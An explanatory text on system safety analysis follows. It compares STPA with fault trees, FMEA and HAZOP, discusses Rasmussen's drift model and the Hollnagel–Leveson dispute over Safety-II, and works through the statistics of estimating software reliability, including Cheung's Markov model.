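The tree, however, can show how much each cause contributes to the risk. The reactor completes about 1,100 eight-hour batches a year. With one alarm a month and a dangerous period of ten minutes per batch, as assumed earlier, the alarm rule would make about one batch in 4,400 overheat. Suppose the water valve also sticks in one batch in 10,000. A tree that included only the valve would put the chance of overheating at 10⁻⁴ per batch, although the true figure is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The STPA analysis would include both causes, but it would not show that the alarm rule was more than twice as likely as the valve to cause overheating.

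In STAMP, Leveson measures risk by how effectively the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. Analysts therefore don't have to invent failure rates for software. But there is no agreed unit for a control's effectiveness, so the measure gives little help to a manager who must choose between two repairs and can afford only one.

### Rasmussen on cost pressure and drift

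Controls that are adequate when a plant opens may become inadequate later. STAMP builds on the work of the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had already described safety as a control problem involving every level of society. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators and industry associations to the company, its managers, its staff and the hazardous process. Laws, policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, while reports and observations pass up.

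Rasmussen complained that researchers had divided these levels among themselves. Lawyers and political scientists studied government, psychologists studied operators, and engineers studied machinery, but few followed a single hazard through all the levels. Technology was also changing faster than management, and legislation was slower still. In the United States, regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed rules.

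Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for less effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to accept more danger. People try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures give these variations a direction.

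Plants with several layers of protection can gradually become much less safe before anyone notices, because neglecting one layer has no immediate effect. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each out of action 1 per cent of the time. All three are out together for a millionth of the time. If cost-cutting raises each figure to 20 per cent, all three are out together for 0.8 per cent of the time, which is 8,000 times as long, yet the plant may still run for years without an accident. The safeguards are also not independent if the same maintenance budget pays for them all, because the budget is then a common cause of failure.

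The standard case is Bhopal, the Indian city where toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Leveson describes how cost cutting and political pressure had led the plant to stop refrigeration, postpone maintenance, reduce its workforce and change its rules for replacing workers on a shift. In her account, the immediate trigger was that somebody washed out pipes without fitting a slip disk, a plate that blocks a pipe. She argues that something else would have set off an accident if this hadn't. A similar leak the year before had done much less harm.

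Union Carbide has long maintained that an employee deliberately put water into the storage tank. The argument about drift doesn't depend on whether this is true, because the weakened safeguards would have made the water more dangerous however it got in.

Rasmussen makes the same claim about the chemical explosion at Flixborough, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge and the reactor at Chernobyl. He says that court reports show a systematic migration towards the accident under competitive pressure, not a coincidence of independent failures. Zeebrugge fits this account well because the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew each made savings in their own area, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. Chernobyl fits less well because a Soviet power station had no competitors, although its staff were under other kinds of pressure.

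All four cases come from disasters, but many companies cut costs without having one. To test the general claim, researchers would need to track the condition of safeguards in companies under different degrees of pressure, including those with no accidents. Leveson argues elsewhere that preventing accidents usually increases productivity. Both claims can be true if neglecting maintenance saves money this year and the resulting accident costs money in a later year, perhaps under another manager.

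Rasmussen was sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because people adapt to it. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Safety campaigns can counter cost pressure, but only while they continue. He preferred to make the boundaries visible and give people practice in working near them. At Bhopal, that could have meant keeping a running list of safeguards out of service and stopping production when the list passed a set limit. Leveson similarly proposes recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and checking whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted a new test.

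### Hollnagel's Safety-II and functional resonance

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel also starts from the way people adapt their work, but he regards adaptation mainly as the reason things go well. He calls the traditional view of safety "Safety-I" and his alternative "Safety-II". In definitions quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Safety-I means as few adverse outcomes as possible, and Safety-II means as many successful outcomes as possible. Safety-II is also "the ability to succeed under varying conditions". Hollnagel (2017) advises people to think about how something can go well and then support that.

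Hollnagel argues that accidents are a poor sample of work. In *Implementing resilient health care* (2018), he asks whether anyone could understand a happy marriage by studying only divorces. The argument appeals particularly to industries with few accidents to study. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022) notes that aviation had its safest year on record in 2012, and that safety must keep improving to prevent accidents from increasing as traffic grows.

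Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, rests on four principles:

- Successes and failures come about in much the same way.
- People continually adjust their work to the circumstances, and these adjustments are approximate because time and information are limited.
- Several ordinary variations can combine to produce an unexpected outcome, even if none of them is large enough to count as a failure.
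- Variations in different functions can amplify or dampen one another, by analogy with resonance in physics.

To apply the method, analysts describe everyday work as a set of connected functions. For each function, they record the input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls. They then look at how the functions vary in practice and how variation in one affects the others.

On the batch reactor, the functions would include adding catalyst, cooling the reactor and responding to alarms. Suppose the operators, before the plant had a computer, habitually turned up the water before adding catalyst, although no procedure required it. The habit would not appear in accident records, because it had prevented accidents, but someone who studied normal batches would discover it, and the programmers could then build it into the software.

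Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) nevertheless calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". She mainly objects that Safety-I is a straw man, because Hollnagel portrays it as mostly reactive when engineers in aerospace and defence have tried to design hazards out in advance since the 1950s. A later paper with the same title, *Safety III* (2026), maintains that Safety-I has not been the prevailing approach in any industry in the past 150 years. The history of fault trees supports Leveson at least for defence, since Boeing's analysts were trying to prevent an accidental missile launch rather than investigating one.

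She also objects that "going right" has no clear meaning. A plant can lose money without being unsafe, and a year without accidents doesn't show that the hazards have gone. Under the alarm rule, for example, the reactor would overheat about once in 4,400 batches, but every batch would pass through the same dangerous ten minutes. Counting the normal batches as successes would therefore be falsely reassuring. Studying how they run could still reveal the danger, so her objection is stronger against Safety-II as a measure of safety than against it as a way of investigating work.

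Leveson criticises FRAM for describing a system without providing a way to analyse the description. Her group's specification of a collision-avoidance system had at least 10⁴⁰ possible states, far too many to examine one at a time, but its mathematical foundation made other kinds of analysis possible, and she sees no such foundation in FRAM. She also argues that FRAM's principles apply only to people and organisations, because a corroding tank or a leaking brake does not make approximate adjustments. This limit is serious if FRAM is meant to explain every accident, but much less so if engineers use it alongside other methods to study human work.

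Some of her objections go too far. She says that neither of the two Hollnagel books she examined explains a real accident by functional resonance, but in 2007 Hollnagel co-wrote a functional resonance analysis of an Alaska Airlines crash. She also argues that different results must have different explanations. In a sense they must, but the difference need not lie in the worker's behaviour. A nurse's shortcut may work a hundred times and then harm a patient because the pharmacy has changed a label. Leveson made a closely related point in her 2004 paper when she argued that workers often have good reasons for departing from written procedures.

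Hollnagel does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply to Leveson. Another critic, Cooper (2020), examines Safety-II together with related movements in workplace safety in *The Emperor has no clothes* and argues that their main propositions remain untested. On the other side, Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, distinguish safety through centralised control from "guided adaptability", in which an organisation helps its people adapt safely to situations nobody planned for.

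The underlying disagreement is about how much designers can foresee. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) explains that Leveson thinks the design should make the system safe, so any accident is the result of a design error. Many supporters of Hollnagel's approach doubt that any design can anticipate enough, so they rely more on people's ability to adapt. Leveson's approach suits the batch reactor because analysts can remove the dangerous period once they have recognised it. Adaptation matters more in an emergency department, where patients arrive with combinations of problems that no designer listed. The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests, since Leveson also wants designs that let people respond flexibly to the unexpected.

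### Where engineers use STPA

Leveson reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and car making, but much less in the chemical industry, where the hazard and operability study is still the usual method. Engineers can begin STPA before a detailed design exists, when changing a requirement is still cheap. They can also use it to analyse security by including deliberate attacks among the causal scenarios.

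Leveson and John Thomas published the standard guide, the *STPA Handbook*, in 2018. SAE International issued a recommended practice for STPA, J3187, in 2022, initially for the car industry. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, includes an example of STPA for automated driving in an informative annex, so manufacturers can follow the standard without using STPA.

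## What comparisons of the methods have found

STPA's growing use doesn't show that it works better than older methods. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, claimed that it identifies more causes than traditional techniques do, and that many of these causes involve no failure. Researchers can test this by applying several methods to one system, but a longer list of causes isn't necessarily better, since some may be trivial, wrong or duplicated. A good test would use several equally skilled teams for each method and check their results against hazards already known from other sources. Published comparisons have generally met only some of these conditions.

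### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Across the groups, each method was applied once to each system, so that neither an easy system nor a strong group could consistently favour one method. The students had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to analyse the system and agree on a list of software safety requirements.

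| Mean result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported ("recall") | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of the types of requirement | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

"Recall" here means the number of requirements from one method divided by the total from all three, so the three figures add up to 1. The term normally means the share of the correct answers that somebody finds. Nobody compared the lists with an independent set of requirements, so a danger that every group missed would not affect the scores. A group could also raise its share by splitting one requirement into three.

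The STPA groups reported about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23 per cent longer, so they reported only about 10 per cent more per minute. The STPA groups' average time was close to the two-hour limit. If some of them ran out of time, STPA takes longer and finds more than the experiment measured.

The difference in recall between STPA and FMEA was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it rests on three group reports for each method, not on 21 separate analyses. STPA's lead over FMEA in types of requirement was small, and the researchers based their list of types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage, because each one covers a single unwanted event, while the experiment scored the methods on requirements for the whole system.

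### Two analyses of one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had done the STPA for an earlier study. Another, a consultant with long industrial experience, then applied FMEA using the same documents, without seeing the earlier results. The researchers found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and concluded that the results were similar.

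Their paper gives two different counts of the hazards found only by STPA. A diagram shows nine, but the table that matches the two lists shows eleven. The difference arises because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each:

| | In the diagram | In the matching table |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by STPA | 9 | 11 |
| Found by both | 13 | 11 STPA hazards, matching 13 FMEA hazards |
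| Found only by FMEA | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 |

The diagram gives nine hazards found only by STPA because it treats the 13 matched FMEA hazards as 13 STPA hazards and subtracts them from STPA's total of 22. The correct figure is eleven. The paper's own percentages for these hazards confirm this, since 18 and 54 per cent, for example, correspond to two and six out of eleven. Counted by the rows of the table, STPA found 22 of the 30 hazards and FMEA found 19.

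Three of the eleven hazards found only by STPA involved unnecessary braking. The FMEA analyst had concentrated on brakes that fail to work, whereas STPA requires analysts to ask when giving a command would be dangerous. But these three could count as one hazard with three causes, which would reduce STPA's lead.

FMEA in turn found two hazards, both with the highest severity score, in which the system fails to switch between automatic and manual braking. The researchers classed none of the hazards found only by FMEA as component interactions, though a failed handover between computer and driver could reasonably count as one. They classed no hazard from either method as human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

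Matching the findings also required judgement. The table lists a missing brake signal, found by STPA, and the brake controller's failure to activate the brakes, found by FMEA, as separate discoveries, although they seem to overlap.

The study gives some support to Leveson's claim, which was about causes rather than hazards. The STPA analyst considered delayed, missing and incorrect signals for many of the hazards, while a typical FMEA entry gave only "software defect" or a communication failure as the cause. But only one analyst used each method, so the difference may come from the analysts' habits rather than the methods.

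### The HAZOP and the hydrogen fire

The chemical industry's usual method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), searches for deviations from the designers' intentions. A team of about five or six people divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe. They describe how each node should behave using parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. They then combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations, and look for the causes and consequences of each.

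The consultancy Primatech warns that a team looking at one node at a time can miss scenarios with causes in several nodes. In Kletz's batch reactor, for example, the gearbox and the cooling water would probably have been in different nodes.

Leveson describes a comparison of HAZOP and STPA by Jamal and colleagues (2022) as the most scientific and useful one. It concerned the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an expert team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results.

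After the plant opened, it had a hydrogen fire. One cause was that no safety function cut off the supply of seal gas, which keeps other gases from leaking, when a reactor called the methanator tripped. The HAZOP had not identified the need for this function.

A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire, using only information that had been available before the plant opened. According to Leveson, this team found the cause and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and in less than half the time. Its members also knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team, though they could ask questions.

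HAZOP's focus on deviations from the design may explain the omission. If the design never called for the valve to close, a valve that stayed open did not deviate from it. An STPA analyst asks what happens if nobody commands the valve to close, even if the design includes no such command.

However, the comparison is biased towards STPA because the researchers studied a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. If each method independently found 80 per cent of dangerous flaws, STPA would find 80 per cent of the flaws that HAZOP had missed, and would look better even though the methods were equally good. Choosing plants where STPA had missed a flaw would give the opposite result.

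John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also appears to have co-written the study. This doesn't make the result wrong, and keeping the team unaware of the fire was a real safeguard. But the people who answered the team's questions may have known about the fire, and even careful answers can reveal what matters. Leveson's account also leaves out how many recommendations STPA produced and which useful HAZOP findings it missed.

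The study is therefore good evidence that STPA can find a flaw that experts missed in a HAZOP. To show that STPA usually finds more, researchers would need to apply both methods to a series of new plants and track what happens at them.

Leveson objects to most other comparisons of STPA with HAZOP because, she says, they often compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners and use very simple systems.

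### Other comparisons

Sulaman and colleagues point out that many early comparisons came from people who had helped develop STPA. In one, Leveson and researchers from Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft. They identified all the causes listed in the existing fault trees, along with others such as delayed commands and feedback. In another, her group reported 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analysis.

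Teikari describes a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute that was a fairer test of the older methods. Analysts applied fault trees, event trees, HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and several other methods to a real reactor design. They didn't know that an accident had already happened at a plant of that design, and only STPA identified a scenario for it. The result is impressive, but it concerns one accident, and Teikari took the account from Leveson's primer.

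He also reports that a researcher named Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada. Song found hazards, failure modes and causes that the system's existing FMEA had not included, but none of them was particularly significant.

Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, compared methods for generating requirements for systems with a lot of software. They preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could go wrong.

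A newer study shows how counts can mislead. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) examined equipment that warns a pilot of an approaching stall and can push the control column forward. A functional hazard assessment identified eight failure conditions, fault trees identified 12 minimal cut sets, and STPA identified 31 unsafe control actions, but only nine of those 31 were absent from the other two analyses.

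These figures count different things. A single failure condition, such as loss of the stall warning, can have several cut sets and several unsafe control actions, so the totals of 31 and eight can't be usefully compared. The nine additions are more relevant, but that count depends on how the researchers decided what was new. In one of their two main examples, the system doesn't tell the pilot about an error in the measured angle of the wing to the airflow during extreme manoeuvres. The functional assessment already listed an unreported error of this kind, without mentioning the manoeuvres, and rated it catastrophic.

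The researchers also scored the methods out of 30 on their own criteria. They gave STPA 24, fault trees 23 and the functional assessment 19, but the one-point difference between STPA and fault trees means little on such a scale.

### How much depends on the analyst

If two people using the same method produce very different lists of risks, a comparison with one person per method reveals little about the methods. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022), a study in *Ergonomics*, measured how consistent analysts were when they repeated their own work using STPA and two other systems methods, and how well their results matched a benchmark. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate consistency and accuracy.

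Analysts may agree more when they investigate an accident that has already happened. Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports results from 30 experts using three methods, including CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two, although the correlations for all three were only weak to moderate. This favours STAMP, on which CAST is based, but the result may not apply to STPA, because analysts using it have to imagine what could go wrong, whereas accident investigators already know what did.

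In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual analysts performed poorly with another systems method, but that combining their results improved accuracy significantly.

If each analyst had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each hazard in a system, three analysts would find 87.5 per cent of the hazards between them, on average. But some hazards are harder to notice than others, just as some inputs are difficult for every programmer. If half the hazards are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance, one analyst still finds half on average, but three find only about 64 per cent because they tend to miss the same ones.

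Adding a different method may therefore be better than adding another analyst who uses the same one. The braking study is consistent with this, since each analyst found hazards the other missed. But it can't show whether a second analyst using the same method would have done as well.

The methods also require different expertise. Teikari says that a HAZOP team needs at least four people but only one who knows the method well. One person can carry out an STPA, but everyone involved needs considerable expertise in it. A company that replaced a HAZOP team with a single STPA specialist would lose the team's combined knowledge, which could offset any advantage of STPA.

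### Knowing when the list is complete

Analysts can't easily tell how much they have missed. The researcher who applied STPA to the braking system was confident that it had given "almost a complete analysis result", but FMEA then identified eight more hazards.

Each method does allow some checks. An FMEA team can confirm that every component has a row in the table, and a HAZOP team can confirm that it has applied the guide words to every node. An STPA analyst can check every command in the control structure for all four types of unsafe control action. The number of cases grows quickly if the analyst also considers every combination of circumstances. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 combinations, so two commands and four types give 8,192 cases.

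Completing all of the cases would not prove the analysis complete. A connection that nobody drew in the control structure, or a relevant condition that nobody thought of, would not appear in any of them. There is also no fixed list of causal scenarios to check against.

The overlap between two separate analyses can give a rough idea of how many hazards remain. Biologists use the same approach to estimate animal populations by seeing how many marked animals they catch again. On the braking system, FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards that STPA had found, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of

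N = 22 × 19 / 11 = 38

The two methods found 30 hazards between them, so this suggests that about eight were still unknown. The estimate assumes that finding a hazard with one method doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. If some hazards are hard to find by any method, the two lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. If the methods are suited to different hazards, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. With only 11 matches, the estimate is uncertain in any case, but it is a good reason not to treat the combined list as complete.

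A benchmark written by experts has a similar weakness. Dallat and Salmon had specialists review the "false alarms", the risks that participants had listed but the benchmark had not, and some looked credible. A study that counts every false alarm as an error may therefore penalise analysts for noticing risks that the experts missed.

### Whether the analysis needs probabilities

STPA produces neither probabilities nor a ranking, so the researchers in the braking study sorted the hazards it identified by severity themselves. But about two-thirds ended up in the "catastrophic" category.

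Critics argue that deciding which dangers to accept or which to fix first requires numbers. Aviation regulators, for instance, set probability targets for serious failures. Nanda and colleagues rated fault trees strongest on quantitative rigour and noted that engineers have to translate STPA's results before they can compare them with numerical rules. One constraint they derived with STPA required a signal path to be available at least 99.999 per cent of the time. Engineers can use STPA to show that losing the signal would be dangerous, but not to work out that figure.

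Leveson replies that a failure probability for software is misleading, because software seldom causes accidents by breaking down at random. If an analyst writes "software fails: 10⁻⁴" in a fault tree, the number looks like a measurement but may not be based on any evidence. Her colleagues made a related objection to the official analysis of the air traffic procedure. They said that nobody could verify its probabilities for human errors, and that it treated the errors as random without suggesting how to prevent them.

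She also warns about analyzing a design after it is largely finished, when changes are expensive and there is strong pressure to conclude that the system is safe. Her example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features. This criticism concerns how people use an analysis, though, and they can misuse a non-numerical analysis just as easily.

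Risk priority numbers can give a poor ranking. The FMEA of the braking system included an attacker who sends false signals by posing as a measuring device. The analyst gave this attack the highest severity but an occurrence score of 1, so it had the lowest risk priority number in the table. An attacker can choose when to strike, so the frequency of ordinary faults is a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. The researchers called the number misleading in this case.

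Leveson's objection is much stronger before engineers know how the software could cause harm than afterwards. For the batch reactor, "the probability that the software fails" had no useful meaning. But once an analyst had recognised the danger in the alarm rule, engineers could use the plant's alarm records to estimate how often it was likely to cause trouble, because the uncertainty was in the plant's circumstances, which they could measure.

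A decision may also need only a rough estimate. Suppose a flow meter costs $50,000 over the life of a plant and would prevent an accident costing $100 million. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of that accident over the same period is greater than one in 2,000. An estimate between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is enough to justify buying it, even though the range spans a factor of ten. If the range is instead one in 100,000 to one in 100, it includes the threshold, and calculating its midpoint more precisely wouldn't settle the decision.

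This suggests using STPA first to find scenarios, then calculating probabilities where evidence supports them. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with STPA in their comparison, but their proposed workflow puts it after the fault trees. The calculated probabilities would then leave out any new danger found with STPA unless the analysts revised the trees.

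## Estimating software reliability from its structure

Engineers can replace an entry such as "software fails: 10⁻⁴" with an evidence-based figure by testing the whole program or by calculating its reliability from that of its modules. The calculation looks much like the one for pumps and power supplies, but programs fail for different reasons, which makes both approaches harder than they are for hardware.

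### Why a program is not like a pump

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) divides hardware failures into overstress, where a single load is too great, and wear-out, where damage accumulates. Neither happens to a program, whose faults are present from the start. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness in a program's failures comes from the environment that supplies its inputs.

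A program's failure probability is the chance that the next input triggers a fault, so it depends on who uses the program. Suppose an invoicing program miscalculates every refund but does everything else correctly. It fails on 1 per cent of transactions at a shop where one transaction in 100 is a refund, but on only 0.01 per cent at a wholesaler where one in 10,000 is a refund.

Software has no equivalent of a safety margin. A bridge that has carried 40 tonnes will carry 30, but a program that handles the values 20 and 40 correctly may fail on 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that designers therefore can't over-engineer a program as they would a beam. They also doubt the common advice to build the function in hardware instead, because hardware designers can make the same kinds of mistake if the function is just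 as complicated.

### Reliability growth models

Programmers usually find faults by running a program until it fails, fixing the cause and running it again. To build a *reliability growth model*, they fit a curve to the record of these failures and extend it to predict how often the corrected program will fail. The first such model appeared in 1972, and Lyu counted more than 100 by 2007. Most assume that programmers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that fixes introduce no new faults, and that the test inputs resemble those in real use.

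Butler and Finelli work through an example, using data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability:

| Faults removed | Measured failure probability per input | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

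The line falls by about three-quarters with each correction. Suppose the program controls an aircraft, receives ten inputs a second and must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. It can then fail on no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. If the line holds, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

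Even this estimate is probably optimistic. The line is already too low by a factor of three at the sixth fault, and the last four measurements fall by only about a third each time. At that rate, the program would need about 65 more corrections. Neither number is reliable, since both extrapolate from a handful of measurements across eleven orders of magnitude.

Testing brings diminishing returns, as Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system show. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

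Growth models can be accurate for modest reliability targets, and engineers can check a model's earlier predictions against later failures before trusting it. The usual obstacle is the test data. Lyu notes that testers seldom choose inputs in the proportions that users will, because they are trying to break the program. Failure data also tend to arrive late in development, when the basic design is hard to change. And because the curve describes the whole program, it can't show which module to improve or what effect replacing a module would have.

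### How long a program must run without failing

Engineers can avoid fitting a curve by leaving the program alone and testing it on realistic demands. If it fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it survives n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, they need enough demands that a program exactly at the limit would survive them all only 1 per cent of the time:

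n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

For a limit of 10⁻⁴, this gives about 46,000 demands without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements for limits down to 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the same rule, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years.

The first of these tests is practical because one test rig can run 46,000 simulated emergencies in less than a year if each takes ten minutes. The second is impractical even with many copies of the system running at once. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system just met the limit of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

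Testing faster than real time helps only when inputs are infrequent. A program that receives one input a day could, in theory, reach the same limit in about 16 months of testing at ten inputs a second. A flight computer already receives ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its capacity to process them. A person or another program must also check each answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

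t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, software has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 without failure and a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. Someone who is confident that it will run for a billion hours without failure must therefore have been nearly as confident before the test.

That confidence might come from the method used to develop the program. But if a method has met an extreme target in all of n previous projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave an 8 per cent chance that the next program will miss the target. Even the ten successes would be hard to establish, because each program would have needed the same impossible test.

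Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a target much looser than 10⁻⁹ per hour for each would be hard to defend.

The test results also apply only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar. If one input in 10,000 is of a new kind that always makes the program fail, that adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, which is as much as the limit in the first example. In one case they describe, developers assured the assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. A record from places with good reception would not have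 revealed this dependence, however long it was.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit in the 1993 paper depends on the system and the available evidence, and is not the universal 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand that some engineers have taken it to be. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, although the main doubt in such tests is whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are accurate. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B.

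Designers can sometimes avoid needing such figures. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that required a lower overall risk also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### Cheung's model

Structural models use what engineers know about the modules. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) observed that a program with known errors can give reliable service to people who don't use the defective parts. He therefore combined each module's reliability with how often users cause it to run.

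In the model, one module has control at a time. When it finishes, it passes control to another with a fixed probability. This makes the program a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state.

A simple example is a program with three modules. A reads a record, B processes it, and C writes the final report. A always passes control to B. If there is another record to read, which happens with probability q, B passes control back to A. Otherwise, B passes it to C, which ends the run. Each time they run, A and C work correctly with probability 0.999, and B with probability 0.99. Engineers can estimate q by counting transfers in a log of real use. If 9,000 of B's 10,000 transfers went to A, the estimate is 0.9.

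Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, set out the calculation as a matrix, M. Each entry is the probability that a module works correctly and then passes control to a particular next module:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| B | 0.99q | 0 | 0.99(1 − q) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nth power of the matrix M gives the probability of going from one component to another in exactly n steps without a failure. Summing these powers from n = 0 upward gives (I − M)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The entry for A to C in this sum is the probability of reaching C from A without a failure. Multiplying that entry by C's reliability gives the reliability of the program.

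This small example can also be solved without matrices. The shortest run goes through A, B and C once. Each extra record adds a factor of q for the return to A and a factor of R_A R_B for another correct pass. Adding up the possible runs gives

R = (1 − q) R_A R_B R_C × (1 + qR_A R_B + (qR_A R_B)² + …)

R = (1 − q) R_A R_B R_C / (1 − qR_A R_B)

| q | Average records per run, if nothing fails | Reliability | Runs that fail |
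|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.988 | 1 in 83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.977 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.899 | 1 in 10 |

The modules are the same in every row, but the program would seem fairly good to someone who processes one record at a time and bad to someone who processes ten.

Programmers can also use the model to decide where to spend effort. At q = 0.9, about 10.1 per cent of runs fail. Making C ten times less likely to fail reduces this to 10.0 per cent, while the same improvement to A reduces it to 9.3 per cent, even though A and C start out equally reliable. The same improvement to B reduces it to 2.1 per cent. Halving the average number of passes without making any module more reliable, for example by reading two records at once, reduces it to 5.4 per cent, provided that the modules are no more likely to fail on two records than on one.

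### When the assumptions break

The most important assumption is that each module fails independently each time it runs. Records in one run are often alike, so if B handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the rest. In the extreme case, A and B either handle all of a run's records or fail on the first. The program's reliability is then 0.988 whatever the value of q, and Cheung's figure of 0.899 is much too low. But if B takes more memory on each pass and never releases it, later passes are more likely to fail than earlier ones, and 0.899 may be too high.

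Assuming independence causes the opposite error, an overestimate of reliability, when a module has a backup. Cheung's model doesn't cover backups, so Wang and colleagues treat a module and its backups as one state that fails only if all of them do. If B had a second version, also with a reliability of 0.99, and the two failed independently, the pair's reliability would be 0.9999 and the program's would rise from 0.899 to 0.988. But separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If the backup fails on a tenth of the inputs on which B fails, the program's reliability is 0.979, so 2.1 per cent of runs fail instead of 1.2 per cent.

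The Markov assumption matters less in this example. If every run contained exactly ten records, instead of ten on average, the reliability would be 0.894. It would matter more if B behaved differently after several returns to A, for example by giving up after the third attempt at a damaged record.

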